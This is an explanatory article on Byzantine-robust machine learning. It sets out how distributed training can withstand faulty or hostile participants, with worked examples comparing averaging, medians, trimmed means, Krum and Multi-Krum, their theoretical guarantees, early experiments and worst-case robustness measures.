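# Machine learning that trusts no single data source or machine

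## What does it mean to learn without trusting any single participant?

Byzantine-robust machine learning is the study of training methods that yield a good model even when some of the data sources or computers are faulty or hostile and nobody knows which. It draws on the engineering of computer systems that keep running when components fail, and on robust statistics, the study of estimates that a few outliers cannot ruin. Most of the work dates from 2017 or later. Guerraoui, Gupta and Pinot's *Robust Machine Learning* (2024) was the first book to give a systematic overview.

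Rachid Guerraoui, who heads the Distributed Computing Laboratory at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, put the aim as a question in EPFL's *Trustworthy AI without Trusted Data* (2025): "can we build trustworthy AI systems without trusting any individual source of data?" After some ten years of work on the theory, he and his team answer yes, based on theorems that hold under certain conditions. For practical uses such as diagnosing cancer or driving a car, however, he thinks the field is still far from the point where anyone can stop worrying.

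### How many machines train one model

Here, a model is a long list of numbers called parameters, written θ, which determine how it turns an input into an answer. A loss function measures how wrong those answers are on a given set of data. Training means adjusting θ to reduce the loss, usually by gradient descent. This method computes the gradient, which has one number for each parameter and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. It then takes a small step in the opposite direction and repeats.

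In distributed gradient descent, a central machine (the server) coordinates n participants, which may be processors in one data centre or institutions in different countries. Participant i holds its own data and so has its own loss, Lᵢ(θ), the average error of the model on that data. At the start of a round the server sends the current parameters to everyone. Each participant computes the gradient of its own loss at those parameters and sends it back. The server then combines the n gradients g₁, …, gₙ into one, in the standard version by averaging them, and updates the model:

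θ(new) = θ(old) − γ · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)/n

Here γ, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The next round starts from the new parameters. In practice, most participants compute the gradient on a small random sample of their data because a full pass would take too long. Even two participants with identical data therefore send slightly different gradients, and this random error is called sampling noise.

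In federated learning, a form of this arrangement, participants such as hospitals, banks or personal devices keep their own raw data and send model updates to the server. In *ByzFL*, a paper on a software library for testing robust training, González, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025) recommend federated learning particularly for healthcare and finance, where law and ethics often prevent institutions from pooling their records.

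### Bugs, breakdowns and attackers

Gradients can go wrong in many ways before they reach the server. EPFL's article lists carelessly entered data, broken sensors, deliberately falsified records, and sound data on a machine that an intruder controls. *Introduction to Robust Machine-Learning*, a tutorial for specialists by Pinot and Gupta (2023), adds software bugs and hardware failures, and treats some kind of misbehaviour as inevitable.

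Meta's team trained the language model OPT-175B on 992 graphics processors and met "a significant number of hardware failures", according to *OPT* (2022). Software errors can be harder to notice, because training may continue and produce a worse model. *TTrace* (2025) describes a tool that looks for such silent bugs in distributed training. The tool caught all 11 known bugs that its developers reproduced from two widely used code libraries, and it found three new ones, which the chip maker NVIDIA confirmed. In some cases the code left out the step that adds up partial results from different machines, so later calculations used only part of the sum.

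Intrusion is the least documented of these causes. In *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, Geller (2026) reported a warning from the security firm Eclypsium that attackers could bias a model by altering the firmware, drivers or other low-level software of its host computer. The warning concerns machines that run finished models, but training machines depend on similar layers of software and presumably have similar vulnerabilities.

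The field uses a single worst-case model for all these faults, the Byzantine participant, which may send the server anything. A guarantee that holds for every possible message covers both the wrong gradient from a broken sensor and the one a clever attacker chooses, so nobody has to predict the type of failure in advance. The model also covers participants that send nothing. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, one of the papers that founded the field, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) have the server record a list of zeros for any participant whose message fails to arrive.

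The Byzantine model assumes that bad participants can collude and have full knowledge of the system, including how the server combines gradients and which gradients the other participants send in the same round. Few real attackers would know this much, but the assumption keeps guarantees from depending on secrecy. A milder model, data poisoning, lets bad participants corrupt their training data beforehand but assumes they then follow the procedure correctly. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) compares the two models.

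The name "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes divisions of an army camped around a city. Their generals must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them are traitors who may do anything. Lamport later explained that he wanted a story because another problem had gained so much attention from being about philosophers at a dinner table. He first made the generals Albanian, since Albania was then a closed country and he expected no complaints, but changed their nationality after a colleague, Jack Goldberg, pointed out that Albanians also lived elsewhere.

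Lamport and his co-authors proved that, with ordinary unsigned messages, the loyal generals can succeed only if they make up more than two-thirds of the total, because a traitor can tell one general to attack and another to retreat. Distributed learning with a server prevents such conflicting messages, since every participant sends its gradient to the server and receives the same parameters back. The learning literature therefore usually assumes that fewer than half of the participants are traitors, rather than fewer than a third.

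### The goal, stated exactly

Let f be the largest number of participants that may be Byzantine, and let H be the set of honest participants, those that follow the procedure on their own uncorrupted data. The server knows n, and usually f, but not H. The honest loss is the average over H alone:

L_H(θ) = (1/|H|) · Σ Lᵢ(θ), summing over the participants i in H

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, call a training method (f, ε)-Byzantine resilient if, despite f Byzantine participants, it outputs parameters θ̂ such that

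‖∇L_H(θ̂)‖² ≤ ε

Here ∇L_H is the gradient of the honest loss, which is the average of the honest participants' gradients, and the double bars denote its length. The bound means that at the final model, the honest participants' gradients nearly cancel out, so no small change to the parameters would reduce their average error by much. The bound must hold whichever participants are Byzantine and whatever they send. It has to be proved rather than measured during training, because the server would need to know H to compute the quantity on the left.

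The definition requires only a small gradient, rather than a small loss, because a neural network's loss can have many valleys, and finding the deepest is in general computationally intractable. The theory of ordinary training also settles for nearly flat points for this reason. For better-behaved problems, *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) uses a stronger definition, which requires the honest loss itself to come within ε of its minimum. If the loss satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, 2μ(L_H(θ) − min L_H) ≤ ‖∇L_H(θ)‖² for some μ > 0, then a squared gradient norm of at most ε puts the loss within ε/(2μ) of the minimum. Both definitions concern error on the data that the honest participants hold, not error on new data, which earlier work had focused on much less, according to *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under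 Byzantine Robustness* (2026).

Ordinary distributed training minimises the average loss over all participants, but a robust method aims to minimise it over only the honest ones. This is because a Byzantine participant can hold any data, and so can have any loss. An attacker that wants the model to misread a road sign can fill its dataset with mislabelled signs, and minimising everyone's loss would then push the model towards that mistake. *Robust Distributed Learning*, by Allouah and co-authors, describes the usual goal as "rendered vacuous" by Byzantine participants. More recent work, including *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (Ruan, Wang and Liu, 2026), still targets the honest loss.

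### Four thermometers

EPFL's article illustrates most of this with a small example. Three sensors record temperatures of 6, 7 and 9 degrees, and a fourth records −20. The mean of the four readings is 0.5, far from any plausible value. The median, halfway between the two middle readings, is 6.5. Someone who knew that the fourth sensor was broken would average the other three and get 7.33.

The example is also a small but complete learning problem. The model has a single parameter θ, the estimated temperature, and each sensor's loss is ½(θ − reading)², so its gradient is θ minus the reading. At the starting point θ = 0, the sensors send −6, −7, −9 and 20. If the server averages the gradients in each round, the estimate settles at 0.5, which minimises the average loss over all four sensors. The average loss over the three honest sensors is lowest at 7.33. If the server instead takes the median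 of the gradients, the estimate settles at 6.5. The honest sensors' average gradient there is 6.5 − 7.33 = −0.83, and its square is about 0.69, compared with about 46.7 at 0.5.

The effect of changing the bad reading matters more than either figure. If −20 becomes −2,000, the mean drops to −494.5 while the median stays the same. If it becomes a million, the median moves to 8. No value of the fourth reading can push the median outside the range from 6.5 to 8, so the squared honest gradient never exceeds 0.69 for these three honest readings. This is an instance of the formal guarantee, with f = 1 and ε = 0.69.

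The calculation never labels −20 as bad. The median is the average of the two middle readings, 6 and 7, so it doesn't directly use the good reading of 9 or the broken sensor's −20. Ignoring good information in this way shifts the result by 0.83 degrees, from 7.33, the mean of the three good readings, to 6.5. The median is one of several aggregation rules, which are functions that turn the n contributions of a round into a single update. Most of the field's effort goes into finding rules that lose little accuracy by ignoring good information.

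### Tolerating culprits or finding them

The more familiar response to a faulty component is to find and remove it. When hardware failures forced Meta's engineers to restart the training of OPT-175B by hand, they paused the run, ran diagnostic tests on the machines, took the flagged ones out of use, and resumed from the last saved copy of the model. This is sensible for broken hardware, but a diagnostic test will not reveal that a healthy machine holds poisoned data, and an attacker may well arrange for its machine to pass.

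Other schemes judge participants by their contributions. *The search for an antidote to Byzantine attacks*, an article from the Abu Dhabi university MBZUAI, describes one that gives each participant a trust score. Updates that reduce the loss on a trusted dataset raise the score, and the scheme smooths the record over time so that one unlucky update from an honest participant does little harm. Ruan and his co-authors leave methods that need a trusted dataset out of their analysis because a server often has no clean data of its own.

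*Coded Robust Aggregation for Distributed Learning under Byzantine Attacks* (2025) acknowledges that a server might identify Byzantine participants by watching for long enough if the same ones misbehaved throughout, because evidence would accumulate. The paper therefore lets the set of Byzantine participants change from round to round, which it regards as the strongest form of attack. A more basic obstacle is that Byzantine participants "cannot be distinguished from honest clients with outlying losses," as *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) puts it. For example, a hospital with unusual patients sends unusual gradients. A scheme that permanently expels outliers will sometimes expel that hospital, and the model will then never learn from its patients.

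A robust aggregation rule limits the influence of extreme contributions separately in each round, so a participant whose gradient had no influence in one round may have plenty in the next. González and colleagues' ByzFL library works this way, and EPFL's article states that it does not try to separate good data from bad. An operator can also do both, replacing machines that are plainly broken and using a robust rule to handle problems the diagnostics miss.

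Computer engineers have long used replication as another way to tolerate faults without finding them. Several processors perform the same computation, and the system adopts the majority result. In 1982 Lamport, Shostak and Pease knew of no other way to build a reliable computer from unreliable parts. The vote works only if all the working processors produce the same output, so they must all start from the same input. Ensuring that they do takes many rounds of messages when faulty processors can send conflicting messages. Lamport, Shostak and Pease thought the problem inherently required this much communication.

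Blanchard and colleagues considered two ways of applying replication to machine learning and rejected both. The participants could agree on a sample of data and each compute the update from it, but then every participant must receive the same data and repeat the same heavy computation, which defeats the purpose of using many machines. Alternatively, they could agree directly on a proposed update, but the proposer may be Byzantine, and the others cannot check that the update was computed correctly from real data. The first approach is also unsuitable for federated learning, which exists to avoid sending everyone the same data.

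Voting also requires answers that match. Pinot and Gupta note that a majority vote is enough when all participants hold the same data and compute exact gradients, because the honest ones then send identical answers. With sampling noise, their answers differ. The thermometers have the same problem, since honest readings of 6, 7 and 9 leave a vote with no winner. Learning needs a rule that can use answers that are close but not equal.

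### What the guarantees still assume

Learning without trusting any single participant still requires some trust. The guarantees depend on assumptions about the participants as a group, and those assumptions can be wrong.

Many rules take f, the assumed maximum number of bad participants, as an input, so somebody must choose it first. The trimmed mean, for example, discards the f largest and f smallest values of each coordinate before averaging, and its guarantee no longer applies if more than f participants are bad. Such a bound is easiest to defend when participants fail independently. A bug in code that every participant runs, like those in the *TTrace* study, could affect all of them at once, and no f below n/2 would cover that.

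Honest participants must also be in the majority (f < n/2). Guerraoui states this as a belief about the world: "We believe that the majority of data is good." If two of the four thermometers read 7 and 9 and two colluding ones both read −20, the median is −6.5, and there is no way to tell from the four numbers which pair is honest. If half or more of the participants are Byzantine, no method can offer a general guarantee.

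Most papers assume that the server is reliable. Blanchard and colleagues state this assumption in a footnote and add that classical replication could remove this single point of failure. Replication suits the server much better than the participants because combining gradients is a fixed calculation, so copies of the server that receive the same gradients should all produce the same result. Some newer methods do not require trust in the server at all.

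The last assumption is the least obvious: honest participants must resemble one another to some extent. A common way to express this is to require a number G such that, for every θ,

(1/|H|) · Σ ‖∇Lᵢ(θ) − ∇L_H(θ)‖² ≤ G², again summing over the participants i in H

The left side is the average squared distance between an honest participant's gradient and the honest average, so G² limits how far apart differences in data can push honest gradients. Without such a limit, as *Robust Distributed Learning* explains, even an approximate solution is impossible in general. To see why, suppose the thermometer reading −20 is correct because it hangs in a cold store, and the one reading 9 is broken. The server receives the same four numbers as before, so the median is still 6.5, but the honest mean is now −2.33, almost nine degrees lower.

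## Why does averaging fail, and what replaces it?

Servers normally average gradients because averaging reduces sampling noise. If k honest participants draw independent samples from the same data, the average of their gradients has 1/k of the variance of a single gradient. However, each contribution moves the average in proportion to its size, and nothing limits that size.

Averaging can fail even when each participant sends a single number. Suppose five participants send 1.0, 1.2, 1.1, 0.8 and 10, and the one sending 10 is Byzantine, so n = 5 and f = 1. The mean of all five is 2.82, more than twice the largest honest value. The mean of the four honest numbers is 1.025, and a good aggregation rule should produce a value close to it without information about which participant is Byzantine.

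### One participant can force any output

An obvious repair is to keep the average but give some participants less weight. Blanchard and colleagues proved that this fails whenever the server chooses the weights in advance. Their lemma covers every rule of the form

F(V₁, …, Vₙ) = λ₁V₁ + λ₂V₂ + … + λₙVₙ

where Vᵢ is the gradient that participant i sends and the weights λᵢ are any non-zero numbers. Let U be any vector at all. If participant n is Byzantine, it can send

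Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ

and the server's output is then exactly U. To check this, multiply Vₙ by λₙ, which leaves U minus the weighted sum of everyone else's gradients. Adding the other gradients back with their weights leaves U.

In the example, every weight is 1/5 and the honest numbers add up to 4.1. To force an output of −3, the Byzantine participant sends 5 × (−3) − 4.1 = −19.1. If the server reduced its weight, the participant could still force −3 by sending a number further from zero. A weight of zero would stop it, but the server would have to know which participant is Byzantine.

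The construction requires knowing the honest gradients, but an attacker can ruin an average with much less knowledge, since any sufficiently large vector will outweigh the others. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2018) gives a version of the attack that reverses training. The attacker sends a vector that cancels the sum of the honest gradients and also subtracts the true gradient g. The mean becomes −g/n, so the server's step increases the loss. FedAvg, FedProx and FedYogi, three well-known federated learning algorithms, all rely on averaging, as González and colleagues point out, so they share this weakness.

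A robust rule therefore cannot be a fixed weighted sum. The influence of one contribution has to depend on what the other participants send.

### One coordinate at a time

The simplest robust rules treat a gradient as d separate numbers, one for each model parameter. For each coordinate, the coordinate-wise median takes the median of the n values, and the trimmed mean drops the f largest and f smallest values and averages the remaining n − 2f. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin et al., 2018) analyses gradient descent with both rules.

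The median of the five numbers is 1.1. The trimmed mean drops 0.8 and 10 and averages 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which also gives 1.1. Both differ from the honest mean by 0.075, while the ordinary mean differs from it by 1.795.

As with the thermometers, the median stays between the smallest and largest honest values as long as fewer than half of the participants are Byzantine. The trimmed mean has the same property. If a Byzantine value remains after trimming, the server removed f larger values, and at most f − 1 of those can be Byzantine, so at least one honest value is larger. By the same argument, at least one honest value is smaller.

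Unlike the trimmed mean, the median doesn't require a value for f. Both rules take little computation. Sorting the n values in each of d coordinates takes O(dn log n) time, which means the time grows at most in proportion to dn log n. The server can also find the median without fully sorting the values, which takes O(dn) time on average, like computing a mean.

Aggregating each coordinate separately can lose a direction that the participants jointly support. Suppose three honest participants send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Their mean is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), but the median in every coordinate is 0, so the model doesn't change.

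### Whole gradients

The geometric median avoids this particular failure by treating each gradient as one point in d-dimensional space. It is the point v that minimises the sum of distances to all contributions:

‖v − V₁‖ + ‖v − V₂‖ + … + ‖v − Vₙ‖

The geometric median minimises the sum of distances to the contributions, while the mean minimises the sum of squared distances. Squaring makes the mean fragile because a contribution's pull then grows with its distance. In the geometric median, every contribution pulls equally hard however far away it is, so a minority cannot outweigh a majority by moving farther out. The rule keeps every participant but uses only the direction in which each contribution lies.

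For single numbers, the geometric median is the ordinary median, so it gives 1.1 in the example. For the three vectors above, it gives (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), the same as the mean. It has no general formula, but Xie and his co-authors cite an algorithm that finds a point whose sum of distances is within a factor 1 + ε of the smallest possible. The algorithm runs in O(dn log³(1/ε)) time, only slightly more than averaging takes. A simpler alternative is the medoid, which is whichever of the n received vectors has the smallest sum of distances to the others.

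In minimum-diameter averaging, the server measures the diameter of every group of n − f contributions, which is the largest distance between any two members. It averages the group with the smallest diameter and discards the other f contributions. The example has five groups of four. The group without the 10 has a diameter of 0.4, and every other group has a diameter of at least 9. The output is therefore 1.025, the mean of the honest contributions.

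The rule works because the server considers at least one group with only honest participants, so the group it chooses has a diameter no larger than that group's. If n > 2f, the chosen group contains at least one honest contribution. Any Byzantine contribution in it is then no farther from an honest one than the diameter of the honest group.

The number of groups to check is n!/(f!(n − f)!), which grows exponentially when f is a fixed fraction of n. There are 38,760 groups with 20 participants and f = 6, and about 3 × 10²⁶ with 100 participants and f = 33. González and colleagues trace minimum-diameter averaging to a 2018 paper, but in 2017 Blanchard and his co-authors had already considered searching for the tightest group and rejected it because it required too much computation.

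### Krum

A method that takes much less computation is to pick the contribution with the smallest sum of squared distances to the others. This withstands one Byzantine participant but not two. If a sixth participant, also Byzantine, joins the example and sends 2.82, the mean of the other five numbers, then the mean of all six is still 2.82. The mean is always the point with the smallest sum of squared distances, so the server picks 2.82. Its sum is 64.5, compared with 80.3 for 1.2, the best honest candidate.

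The colluder sending 10 has no chance of being selected. It only moves the mean to its partner's value, so that the partner is selected. If it sends 1,000 instead, the partner sends 200.82 and is selected again. Two colluders can thus move the output as far as they like, because the sum includes even the most distant contributions.

Krum, the rule that Blanchard and his colleagues proposed in 2017, leaves those remote contributions out. They named it after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine Empire. Each contribution's score is the sum of its squared distances to only its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours:

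s(i) = Σ ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖², summing over the n − f − 2 contributions j closest to i

The server then uses the single contribution with the lowest score, breaking ties by participant number. In the five-number example, n − f − 2 = 2, so each score adds two squared distances:

| Contribution | Squared distances to its two nearest neighbours | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.04 + 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 1.0 | 0.01 + 0.04 | 0.05 |
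| 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 1.2 | 0.01 + 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 77.44 + 79.21 | 156.65 |

Krum's output is 1.1. It also resists the two colluders above. With six numbers and f = 2, each score still uses two neighbours, and 2.82 scores 5.58 while 1.1 scores 0.02. (Krum's general guarantee would need a seventh participant here.)

The number of neighbours matters because the score uses n − f − 2 of them, one fewer than the n − f − 1 honest peers each honest participant has. At least one honest peer is therefore left out of the neighbourhood, and every neighbour, including any Byzantine one, is at least as close as that peer. Distances between honest contributions thus limit every honest participant's score, whatever the attackers send.

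Krum selects a Byzantine contribution only if it scores at least as low as every honest one. Other Byzantine contributions can make up at most f − 1 of the n − f − 2 neighbours used to compute its score, so it must also be close to honest contributions. Every contribution has at least n − 2f − 2 honest neighbours. The proof divides by this number, which must be positive, so Krum's guarantee requires n > 2f + 2.

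Krum also avoids the exponential search because it compares pairs rather than groups, and 100 participants form only 4,950 pairs. Computing the distances takes O(n²d) time, and sorting each participant's list of distances adds O(n² log n), for a total of O(n²(d + log n)). A 2020 patent application by the same researchers, *Byzantine Tolerant Gradient Descent For Distributed Machine Learning With Adversaries*, replaces the sort with a faster selection step and reduces the expected time to O(n²d), about n times as long as averaging takes. Earlier methods for getting computers to agree on a vector despite Byzantine faults needed time of order n^d, which is tolerable for robots meeting in two or three dimensions but impossible for a model with billions of parameters.

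### What the 2017 theorem promises

The theorem guarantees that Krum's output, on average, points to the same side as the true gradient g, so that training still moves downhill. It also limits how erratic the output can be. Besides n > 2f + 2, it assumes that honest participants draw independent samples from the same distribution and that their sampling noise is small enough:

η(n, f) · √d · σ < ‖g‖

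Here √d · σ is the typical length of the error in one honest gradient, and η is a factor given by

η² = 2 · ( n − f + [ f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1) ] / (n − 2f − 2) )

For 20 participants and f = 6, η is about 14.4, so the noise must be less than a fourteenth of the gradient's length. If noise and gradient are equally long, the sample would have to be more than 200 times larger to meet this condition, because noise shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. Xie and colleagues derived a corresponding factor of √(n − f) for the coordinate-wise median, or 3.7 here.

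The condition must also fail eventually, because the gradient shrinks as training approaches a minimum and the noise generally does not. From then on, attackers can hide in the noise and bias the output. The theorem therefore guarantees only that training reaches a region where the loss is almost flat.

### Multi-Krum

Krum uses one gradient and discards the other n − 1, most of which are honest. Multi-Krum instead averages the m gradients with the lowest scores, and m = n − f is a common choice. In the example, Multi-Krum with m = 4 averages 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 and returns 1.025, the mean of the honest gradients.

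In the first version of Multi-Krum, Blanchard and his co-authors ran Krum, removed the winner, and repeated this until they had m gradients, which multiplied the computation by m. They suggested computing the scores only once but left open whether that was safe. *Supplementary proofs*, a technical report on the robust training system AggregaThor, later proved that Multi-Krum is resilient. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) derived the first limits on its robustness coefficient, which measures the worst-case distance from the honest average. They also list papers whose authors prefer Multi-Krum to Krum. The original Krum is still available in Flower Labs' *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.krum* (2025), which implements it for users of the company's federated learning framework.

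The definition of Krum varies between papers, which can change its output. Bareilles and his co-authors use the n − f nearest contributions, including the contribution being scored, so each is compared with n − f − 1 others, one more than in the 2017 definition. With three neighbours instead of two in the five-number example, 1.0 scores 0.09 and 1.1 scores 0.11, so Krum picks 1.0. Multi-Krum with m = 4 still gives 1.025.

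The table below sets the rules side by side, using the 2017 score for Krum and Multi-Krum.

| Rule | What it discards | Computing time | Output for 1.0, 1.2, 1.1, 0.8, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Nothing | O(nd) | 2.82 |
| Coordinate-wise median | All but the middle one or two values per coordinate | O(nd) on average | 1.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 2f values per coordinate | O(nd log n) with sorting | 1.1 |
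| Geometric median | How far away each contribution lies | O(nd log³(1/ε)), approximately | 1.1 |
| Minimum-diameter averaging | f whole contributions | Exponential in n if f/n is fixed | 1.025 |
| Krum | All but one contribution | O(n²(d + log n)) | 1.1 |
| Multi-Krum, m = n − f | f whole contributions | O(n²(d + log n)) | 1.025 |

The two results were perfect largely because the attack was crude. If the Byzantine participant sends 1.3 instead of 10, the tightest group of four is 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. Minimum-diameter averaging and Multi-Krum then both discard the honest 0.8 and return 1.15. The median stays at 1.1, and plain averaging, at 1.08, is more accurate than all three. Attackers who stay this close to the honest values are much harder to handle than those in the early experiments.

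### The first experiments

*Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, NIPS 2017) presents Krum with both theory and experiments, and the researchers' patent application describes a matching set of experiments in detail. Twenty participants trained a small neural network to recognise spam, and each honest one computed its gradient on only three emails per round. In one set of runs, a third of the participants sent random vectors with a standard deviation of 200. The network made no progress with averaging, but with Krum it learned as if those participants were absent. When every participant was honest, though, it learned faster with averaging than with Krum.

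Blanchard and colleagues tested whether larger samples could remove this handicap under a stronger attack. The tasks were spam filtering and MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. In the attack, 45% of the participants computed an accurate gradient on the whole dataset and sent its opposite, greatly scaled up. Once honest participants used 20 examples per round, Krum under attack was as accurate after 500 rounds as averaging without any attack.

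Going from 3 examples to 20 makes each honest participant do almost seven times as much work, though the inventors describe it as a slight increase in sample size. If these runs also had 20 participants, 45% would be nine attackers, one more than the condition n > 2f + 2 allows. Krum would then have worked slightly outside the range its theorem covers, at least against this attack.

Multi-Krum did better. With m = n − f and a third of the participants Byzantine, it trained a spam filter as efficiently as averaging did with no Byzantine participants. The experiments also included a mixture that averages in round t with probability 1/t and uses Krum otherwise, so that training starts fast and becomes safer later. Without attackers, the mixture was faster than Krum but slower than Multi-Krum.

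The referees disagreed about the paper, according to NIPS's review page for *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017). One objected that Krum "lags far behind simple averaging" when nobody attacks, could not think of a case in which a third of the machines would be hostile, and voted against the paper to the end. Another noted that the datasets were small enough for a single machine and that 500 rounds was an early stage of training. Even at 100 examples per round, a participant would see 50,000 examples, fewer than the 60,000 in MNIST. The same referee questioned setting m to n − f, since in practice nobody knows f, the number of attackers.

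In a 2018 MNIST experiment in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, averaging reached 88.0% accuracy without attackers but only 76.8% with them. The coordinate-wise median reached 87.2% under attack.

Xie and his colleagues compared more rules, including one of their own, under the same conditions, with 20 participants, samples of 32 images and ten repetitions of each run. Their rule, the mean around the median, averages the n − f values closest to the median in each coordinate. Without attackers, the differences were tiny. Multi-Krum, the geometric median and the mean around the median were about as fast as averaging, the coordinate-wise median was slightly slower, and Krum and the medoid were slowest.

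Six of the 20 participants then sent the negative sum of all honest gradients, multiplied by 10²⁰. The mean around the median was unaffected, Multi-Krum was nearly as good, and Krum learned more slowly but reached the same accuracy. The geometric median and the coordinate-wise median ended at bad solutions, although both come with proofs.

A likely reason is that all six attackers pushed in the same direction. If six of 20 values in a coordinate are hugely negative, the median falls between the fourth- and fifth-smallest of the 14 honest values. It stays within the honest range, as the theory predicts, but it is too low in every round. Rules that drop the six extreme values don't have this bias. The proof for the median assumes low sampling noise. With more noise, the honest values spread out and the bias grows.

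The ranking reversed in a test that imitated data corruption rather than hostile participants. Xie's team flipped bits in one of the 20 values for each of the first 1,000 coordinates. The errors could fall on different participants in different coordinates, so Krum might have no clean gradient to choose. Krum and Multi-Krum got stuck at bad solutions, and only the coordinate-wise median and the mean around the median withstood the errors.

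### The price of robustness

Robust rules limit attackers by ignoring or discounting information, much of it from honest participants. This loses information even when there are no attackers, because the server cannot verify that everyone is honest.

If honest gradients differ only through sampling noise, robust rules learn more slowly than averaging. *Supplementary proofs* gives Multi-Krum's speed without attackers as √(m/n) of averaging's speed. With n = 20 participants and f = 6, Multi-Krum averages m = 14 gradients and runs at about 84% of full speed. Krum, with m = 1, runs at about 22%. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2019), in *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning*, proved a ratio of m/n for another rule, multi-Bulyan, where m = n − f. That ratio is 70% in this example and approaches 100% when almost all participants are honest. The median is also less efficient than the mean. For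 a large number of normally distributed values, its variance is about 1.57 times that of the mean, so it needs about 57% more participants for the same precision.

The operator's choice of f determines part of this loss. If the operator cautiously sets f = 6, Multi-Krum discards six gradients every round, whether there are six attackers or none.

The loss is more serious when honest participants hold different data. If the fifth number in the example is 1.9 and comes from an honest participant, the honest mean is now 1.2. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum still give 1.1. Minimum-diameter averaging and Multi-Krum, which did best against the 10, now do worst because they discard the 1.9 and give 1.025.

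If the 1.9 is an accident of sampling, a different participant will probably be the outlier in the next round, and further training can make up for the loss. More training will not help if the 1.9 reflects a lasting difference in data, like that of the hospital with unusual patients, because the loss can then recur in every round. Techniques such as nearest-neighbour mixing are meant to reduce this loss by averaging each contribution with those closest to it before the server applies a robust rule.

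## How close can a rule come to the honest average?

In the five-number example, Multi-Krum gave one of the best answers when the fifth number was a hostile 10 and one of the worst when it was an honest 1.9. A well-chosen example can make almost any rule look good or bad. A fair comparison therefore has to use each rule's worst result over every possible set of contributions.

Statisticians call this problem robust mean estimation. Given n vectors, of which up to f may be arbitrary, the task is to estimate the average of the others. Bareilles and colleagues cite a 2021 proof that this problem is equivalent to robust distributed learning with gradients. Many questions about training therefore reduce to questions about a single round.

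### Measuring the worst case

Allouah and colleagues introduced the standard measure in *Fixing by Mixing*. An aggregation rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any vectors x₁, …, xₙ and any group S of n − f of them,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/|S|) · Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖², summing over the i in S

S is the group of honest participants and x̄_S is their average. The left side is the squared distance between the rule's output and the honest average. On the right, κ multiplies the honest participants' variance, which is their mean squared distance from that average. The inequality must hold for every group S because the server doesn't know which group is honest.

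Dividing by the variance makes the measure independent of units, since doubling every vector quadruples both the squared error and the variance. It also accounts for the difficulty of the problem, because a Byzantine participant can pass for honest more easily when the honest ones disagree more. If all honest participants send the same vector, the variance is zero and the rule must return exactly that vector.

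Krum's 2017 theorem required independent gradients from one distribution with little noise, but the new definition assumes nothing about where the honest vectors come from. It is also stricter than two other criteria, which compared the error with the largest squared distance between any two honest vectors. *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (2023) points out that this distance always exceeds the variance.

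A rule that satisfies the definition for one κ also satisfies it for every larger κ, so the definition alone doesn't give each rule a single score. Bareilles and colleagues therefore define the robustness coefficient κ* as the smallest κ that works, or equivalently the worst possible ratio of squared error to honest variance:

κ*(F) = sup ‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² / [ (1/|S|) · Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖² ]

The supremum (sup) ranges over all inputs and all groups S of n − f vectors. A proof that covers every input gives an upper bound on κ*, and a single bad example gives a lower bound.

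González and colleagues include a worked example of the trimmed mean with their ByzFL library. Three honest participants send (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9), whose average is (4, 5, 6). A Byzantine participant sends that average with its sign reversed, (−4, −5, −6). In the first coordinate, the trimmed mean with f = 1 drops the smallest and largest values, −4 and 7, and averages 1 and 4 to get 2.5. The full output is (2.5, 3.5, 4.5).

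This is 1.5 too low in each coordinate, so the squared error is 3 × 1.5² = 6.75. Two of the honest vectors lie at a squared distance of 27 from the honest average and the third equals it, so the honest variance is 54/3 = 18. The ratio is 6.75/18 = 0.375.

The server would receive the same vectors if (7, 8, 9) were the Byzantine one and the reversed one were honest. In that case the honest average is (⅓, ⅔, 1), and the same output has a ratio of 0.46, the largest for any choice of three honest vectors. So κ* is at least 0.46 for the trimmed mean with four participants and f = 1.

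### A floor for every rule

Suppose 16 of 20 participants send 0, the other four send 1, and f = 4. If the 16 zeros are the honest contributions, their variance is zero, so any rule with a finite κ must output exactly 0.

But the four ones may be honest, and four of the zeros may be Byzantine. The honest group then has four ones and 12 zeros, with an average of 0.25 and a variance of 0.1875. The server receives the same 20 numbers, so it still outputs 0. The squared error is 0.0625, and its ratio to the variance is 0.0625/0.1875 = ⅓.

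The same argument works for n − f zeros and f ones. When the ones are honest, the honest average is f/(n − f) and the variance is f(n − 2f)/(n − f)². The squared error of the output 0 is f²/(n − f)², and dividing it by the variance gives

κ* ≥ f/(n − 2f)

Allouah and colleagues proved this bound. It holds for every rule, however much computing power the server has, because the server can't tell from the received numbers which case is true. A compromise output such as 0.125 would halve the error in the second case, but in the first case it would give a positive error with zero variance, so no finite κ would be enough.

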